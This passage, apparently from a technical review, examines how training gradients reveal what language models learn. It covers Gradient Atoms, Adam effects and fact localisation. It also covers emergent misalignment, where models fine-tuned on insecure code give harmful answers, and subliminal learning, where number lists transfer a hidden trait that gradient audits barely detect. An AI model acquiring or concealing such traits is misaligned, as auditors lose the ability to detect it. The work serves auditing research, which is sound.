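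Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The training changed only the 2.2 million weights in the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen query and value matrices. Step 2 reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers, and step 3 produced 500 atoms.

Only five atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the others noise or overly broad mixtures. The top five correspond to short factual answers (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes/no answers (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). Bulleted and numbered lists have separate atoms with lower coherence.

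The atoms group documents by type of task rather than topic, so trivia questions about history and science end up together. The overlap formula partly explains this, because two documents that both have the answer "Yes" have similar error vectors, whatever the questions are about. Four of the top five atoms also involve very short answers. A long answer adds many token pairs that no other document shares, which lowers the cosine similarity, so coherence may partly measure how short the answers are. Rosser notes that instruction data favours task types and that more natural text might produce different atoms.

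To test whether the atoms affect behaviour, Rosser steered the model with five of them, at five strengths in both directions. For each atom, a pattern-matching script checked the responses to 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across all settings:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
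| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Requests for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is far too large to be chance. If the rate covers all 100 questions, most of the roughly 40 neutral ones must have received lists too, so the change produces lists whether or not they suit the question. The small increases are less convincing because the standard error of a rate near 50% is about five percentage points with 100 questions, and the table shows the best of ten settings.

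A low rate is also hard to interpret. Rosser calls the third behaviour "systematic refusal", but it consists of asking for input the user forgot to include. At the setting that reduced it to 0%, the model replied "Okay." to incomplete requests. For yes/no answers, the model lost coherence at high strengths. Almost any damage to a model could stop it from producing a particular format, so these results need a comparison with random weight changes of the same size, which Rosser doesn't report. Rosser also writes that all five atoms suppressed their behaviour "to near zero", although code fell only to 28%.

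Coherence was a poor guide to how well an atom steered. The atom for bulleted lists had a coherence of 0.103 and the largest effect, while the one for yes/no answers had a coherence of 0.647 and raised its behaviour by only 12 points. Rosser suggests that steering also depends on how far the model already shows the behaviour by default. Another possible reason is that coherence can be low even when a shared habit dominates the total update. If the documents' gradients share one part and nothing else, their average cosine similarity is the fraction of squared length in that part. In the example with 400 documents, this is about 0.01, which would count as incoherent here. A threshold on coherence could therefore discard real habits that many varied documents teach weakly.

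The gradients also come from the model after fine-tuning, so they show how each document would change the model now, which may differ from how it changed the model earlier. Garima and colleagues found that different examples stood out at different checkpoints in the training of an image classifier.

### Predicting early gradients from word statistics

At the very start of training, one can work out the total gradient without running the model. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simplified transformer. The idea is easiest to see when all the weights start at zero, so the model gives each of the |V| tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/|V|.

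In their model, the input for each token is a vector with a 1 at that token and zeros elsewhere. The error vector at the output has 1/|V| in every entry, less one at the token that actually comes next. The gradient of the output matrix is the average of the outer products of these inputs and errors, which amounts to counting pairs of neighbouring words. After one step the output matrix is ηB, where

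B_ij = P(i) · (P(j | i) − 1/|V|)

P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j | i) is how often j comes directly after it. If "red" makes up 1% of the text and "truck" follows it a tenth of the time, the pair's entry in B is about 0.001.

The other matrices start to learn later. The error has to pass back through the output matrix to reach the value matrices, so these don't change until the second step. The attention scores affect the output only through the values, so their matrices don't change until the third step. For the first few steps, each matrix is close to a leading term, the largest part of its accumulated updates. Im and colleagues build these terms from three tables of word statistics:

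- The bigram table B links a word to those that tend to come right after it, such as "red" to "truck".
- The interchangeability table BᵀB links words that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- The context table links a word to those that appear anywhere before it, such as "fish" to "pond".

The output matrix follows the bigram table, and the value matrices combine the bigram and context tables. The attention matrices use all three tables to strengthen links to earlier words that help predict the next word. Reversed attention shows the same kind of change for a single prompt, while here it is averaged over the whole corpus.

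The proof assumes that the model has no MLP layers, that its weights start at or near zero, and that each gradient step uses the whole corpus. It also covers very little training, at most five steps for a three-layer model with texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005.

The match lasted much longer in practice. Im and colleagues trained such a model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At that learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. At a learning rate ten times higher, the model learned more and its weights matched the prediction less closely. All similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

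Im and colleagues removed these terms from one matrix at a time to measure how much the model relies on them, which cosine similarity doesn't show. Removing the term from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, worse than guessing every word with equal probability. The loss rose to between 6.19 and 6.53 for the value matrices and never exceeded 5.36 for the attention matrices. The theory predicts the direction of the attention weights well, but the model hardly depends on the predicted term in those weights at this stage.

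They also tested Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP layers and several attention heads per layer. They couldn't compare its weights with the word tables directly, so they compared which tokens each layer treats as similar. Early in training, agreement with the tables was strong in nearly every layer. The model later drifted away from these simple associations, starting with the lower layers.

### What each method needs beforehand

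Influence functions, TracIn and the method of Li and colleagues all need a query, so someone must already have noticed or guessed the behaviour being investigated. They also need the trained model and the training examples, and must rescore every example for each new query.

Gradient Atoms require the documents and the model but no query. Processing the 5,000 documents took about 25 minutes, not counting the curvature estimates. Someone still has to read the documents behind each atom and decide what they have in common, which would be hard if the data carried a trait that a reader could not see.

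The leading terms require only the corpus and the form of the model, so researchers can compute them before training begins. They describe general associations between words in a model trained from scratch. Researchers can't use this analysis to predict what a model will learn from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from weights that are far from zero.

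## From one gradient step to trained behaviour

A gradient that reads as "Paris" shows what one small step would do to the current model, but many other things can affect how the model behaves after training.

### Later steps start from different weights

In the four-token example, the first gradient raises "France" along with "Paris" because their rows are similar. The table shows what happens if we keep moving the final vector towards "Paris" with η = 0.5 and recompute the gradient at each step:

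| Steps | Paris | France | Barcelona | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At first, "Paris" and "France" both gain probability from "Barcelona". Once "Barcelona" has little left, "Paris" gains at the expense of "France", whose probability falls towards zero if training continues. The first gradient gives the correct direction for the first step, but a forecast based on it would wrongly show "France" continuing to rise.

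### What Adam does to the gradient

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, then multiplies by the learning rate. On the first step this amounts to dividing each gradient entry by its own size, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the gradient's sign.

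Katz and colleagues note that this leaves the error vectors alone but changes the rank and weighting of the update. The three-by-three gradient from the two-token example shows how. Its rows were (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (4, −2, 1), and its rank was 2. The signs are

(1, −1, 0)

(1, 0, 1)

(1, −1, 1)

and this matrix has rank 3. The update now contains a direction that is not a combination of the two error vectors.

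With a single token, the rank stays at one because the sign of a product is the product of the signs, so the update is the outer product of sign(x) and sign(δ). If the entries of δ follow a bell curve, sign(δ) has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with δ, so the words read from it should mostly stay the same. The weighting of the neurons is lost, since a barely active neuron in FF2 changes as much as the most active one.

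Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested whether the optimiser changes which training examples matter. They estimated each example's value by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the plain gradient rule to small batches. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058. Such estimates are noisy, so the agreement between two SGD runs would be a useful baseline.

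They then compared the overlap score from *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, which assumes SGD, with true contributions under Adam. Their abstract gives a correlation of 0.11, but their list of contributions gives 0.74, so the size of the error is unclear. A version that uses Adam's own update direction exceeded 0.99. Given a paraphrase of a Wikipedia passage, this version ranked the original about 7th on average, while the SGD version ranked it 150th. A keyword search gave it an average rank of 1.4, but did worse than both versions when the text shared only a topic with the passage.

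### Many targets at once

The readings so far came from one prompt and one target. When every position has its own target, the error vector at "Messi" below the top layer mixes the next token with later ones. A batch of 500 texts with 1,000 tokens each gives half a million pairs of vectors, but an MLP matrix in GPT2-medium has a rank of at most 1,024, so listing the pairs no longer simplifies the gradient.

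Contributions can also cancel. Suppose a batch contains the same prompt ten times, followed by "Barcelona" seven times and by "Paris", "France" and "music" once each. The text with "Paris" has a large gradient, and its readout is the one we saw before. But the average error at the logits is

p − q

where q gives the frequency of each target in the batch. The model's probabilities already match these frequencies, so the average is zero and the step does not promote "Paris" at all. For identical prompts, a batch teaches only the difference between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. Across different prompts the cancellation is partial and depends on how much their activations overlap.

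Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, used the cosine similarity between the gradients of low-confidence examples to predict how many examples a task would need. Their predictions had an error of 8.6% and typically saved hundreds of annotations per task. The method predicts how quickly a model will learn a task, which is easier than predicting what else it will learn in the process.

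### When the target is the model's own answer

In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer and receives a score. The simplest policy gradient treats each sampled token t as the target and multiplies its loss by the advantage A, the amount by which the answer beat the average. The error at the logits is then

A · (p − e_t)

A negative advantage reverses the reading. The sampled token now tends towards the top of the readout, where the update removes it.

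Suppose the four-token model samples "Barcelona" and receives A = −1. A step on the logits changes them in proportion to −0.3 for "Barcelona" and +0.1 for each of the others. The logits for "Paris" and "music" rise equally because this gradient contains no information about which answer would have been better. To learn that "Paris" is the better answer, the model has to sample it at some point and score well for it.

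If every possible answer had the same advantage, the average gradient over many samples would be zero, since Σ_t p_t · (p − e_t) = 0. The model therefore learns from differences between scores, which a single sample does not contain. This simple method also applies one advantage to the whole answer, so the readout shows which tokens the step promotes but not which of them were responsible for the score. In a correct proof, for example, a polite opening gets the same advantage as the decisive line.

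### Why a small gradient is ambiguous

A fact the model has already learned produces almost no gradient, so the gradient of a long text mostly reflects the model's bad predictions.

A layer may also have a small gradient because its neurons are inactive, because contributions from several positions cancel, or because it doesn't affect the prediction. If the probability p(t) from the forward pass is already close to one, a small gradient is no evidence that the layer is irrelevant. If p(t) is low and the gradient is still small, finding out why requires intervening on the layer.

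Small gradients don't always produce small weight changes. If every gradient shrank by a factor of 100, Adam's running averages would eventually shrink with them, and the steps would return to nearly their old size.

### Where the update lands

A large update at a layer is poor evidence that the layer stores the fact, partly because the size of a gradient depends on the other weights. Consider a model that multiplies its input first by a = 10 and then by b = 0.1. For an input of 1, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight equals the other weight, so it is 0.1 for a and 10 for b. Gradient descent therefore changes b a hundred times as much as a, because a small change to b has a hundred times the effect on the output.

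Researchers met a related problem when they located facts by intervening on activations. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact is stored where the edit was made. Nor does it show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that editing the chosen component is necessary, or that this component is the best place to edit. For example, forward pass shift and ROME write at different positions but succeed equally often on the edited prompt.

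More recent evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and extracted the directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Removing the same persona directions from the weight gradient had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

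So directions that matter in the activations need not matter in the gradient, even with the same model and training data. Training can presumably rebuild these directions through other changes to the weights. But the comparison is imperfect, because intervening on the activations also removed the narrow behaviour that the data was meant to teach. The intervention may therefore have blocked other learning as well as the misalignment.

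### A trait that the data never mentions

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harder test for gradient readings. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as wolves, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number in the right format and fine-tune a student, a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these lists. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal.

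In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Nief and colleagues found that "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The effect was fragile, peaking at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank limits how complex a change the adapters can make) and vanishing when they trained all the weights. The system prompt mattered even more. A student trained and tested with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen.

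A short derivation shows how unrelated data can carry a trait. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number prompts change by JΔ, where J is the Jacobian of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is

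η · JᵀJΔ

and the dot product of this step with Δ is η · |JΔ|², which is never negative. If Δ was itself a gradient step on a loss for loving wolves, the student's step also lowers that loss, to first order, unless the change left the teacher's numbers unaffected. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar one-step result from the fact that both models have the same Jacobian at the start.

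This guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Suppose a model has two weights, θ_1 and θ_2, its number output is θ_1 + 0.1 · θ_2, and its liking for wolves is θ_2. The teacher raises θ_2 by 1, so its number output rises by 0.1. A student that starts with both weights at zero and trains until its output matches the teacher's ends at θ_1 ≈ 0.099 and θ_2 ≈ 0.0099. It reproduces the teacher's numbers exactly but acquires only about 1% of the teacher's increased liking for wolves.

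*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem covers only the student's first step and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas a prompted teacher has the same weights as the student.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the alignment through training in a small network for handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits. It still classified digits with 55.3% accuracy on average, where chance is 10%.

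The gradient of the student's training loss overlapped positively with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the aligned component at every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. The transfer therefore depended on a component that would be too small to see in the readout of any one step.

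### Could a readout reveal the trait?

The formula for the first error vector gives little reason to expect "wolf" in the readout. Every target in a list of numbers is a number or a separator, and "wolf" presumably has a probability near zero at each position. The readout should therefore consist mostly of numbers and tokens with similar rows.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for the trait in the average residual-stream gradients of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used two kinds of teacher, one with a system prompt and one with a steering vector for the animal added to its activations. For steered teachers, the gradients correlated with the steering vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, adding the average gradient to the activations also shifted the model's preference towards the right animal. But the match was too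 weak for any animal word to appear among the top tokens, and for prompted teachers neither test showed anything. Hadley and Gultepe also had the correct vectors to compare against, which an auditor would not have.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) did find a signal for prompted teachers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gradient on ordinary numbers minus the gradient on a prompted teacher's numbers had a small, consistent component along the teacher's average change in activations. This is compatible with the negative result, because a direction can be present but too weak to read. The result also suggests that an auditor should compare a suspect dataset with a clean one from the same model, if one is available.

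Blank and colleagues argue that Adam is necessary for the trait to transfer. A few LoRA weights had very large gradients that dominated the SGD updates, whereas Adam scaled those gradients down. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, achieved transfer with plain SGD on all the weights of Pythia-160M, using a much higher learning rate than for Adam. Neither Adam nor LoRA is therefore necessary in general. Much larger chat models may still behave differently, and Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's success with SGD.

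Tang and colleagues also found that a shared starting point helps greatly but is not essential. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the animal more than every control did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in initial weights and data order, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points.

Another experiment replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference, and students based on OLMo, another open model, acquired 5–36%. For Pythia, a good readout of the gradient might therefore list the numbers that carry the trait, but nobody would see a connection to elephants in them.

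The accumulated update can be easier to read than the gradient. Hadley and Gultepe applied the logit lens to the average change that training made in the activations of steered students and found tokens such as "Cats" and "owl". The changes in prompted students remained mostly unreadable. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses word directions from the base model to identify traits from the LoRA update itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a system prompt under which the model would have produced the data, which gives a description in words without examining weights.

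### Gradients as forecasts

Nadaf tested whether the first gradient predicts emergent misalignment. For each of 75 groups of prompts, he measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. He then computed how far the first Adam step on a dataset would move this margin. The predictions correlated with the actual movement at 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 training steps.

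Most of this correlation came from differences between prompts. Some margins move easily whatever the training data, and the first gradient shows which. Differences between datasets were much less useful. In 69% of the groups, insecure code pushed the margin further than the same code presented as teaching material. But ordinary chat had a higher cosine similarity with misalignment (0.023) than insecure code did (0.019). When a judge rated free-form answers after training, the insecure-code models were misaligned 1.8–5.2% of the time and the teaching-material models 4.5–8.0%, the opposite of the expected order. At least in this one model, the gradient was a good predictor of the margin but a poor predictor of behaviour.

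*Follow the Gradient* (2026) starts from the harmful answers that a model gives after training on insecure code, and tests whether their gradients align with those of the training examples. This can help trace a known failure, but a forecast has to be made before anyone has seen the answers. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) sets that task, which is to estimate from a dataset and an untrained model whether unintended behaviour will emerge.

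Any gradient method for this task should have to beat simpler forecasts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests predictions across 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and reports results well above chance from a forecaster that does not use the target model. Such a forecaster may do poorly on datasets made up of number lists, where even a weak gradient signal could help.

| Question | Does a gradient reading answer it? | What else it takes |
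|---|---|---|
| Which tokens would a small SGD step on this example promote? | Yes | A check for the lens's own errors |
| Which positions and layers would that step change most? | Yes | The lengths of both inputs and errors |
| Would training on this example help with another one? | With further evidence | The other example's gradient and the state of the optimiser |
| What will a whole training run teach? | With further evidence | Gradients from many examples and checkpoints, then tests of behaviour |
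| Does the model already know this fact? | No | The target's probability, also on paraphrases |
| Where does the model store it? | No | Interventions on activations and weights |
| Does the data carry a trait that nobody has thought to look for? | Not so far | A clean dataset for comparison, or tests after training |
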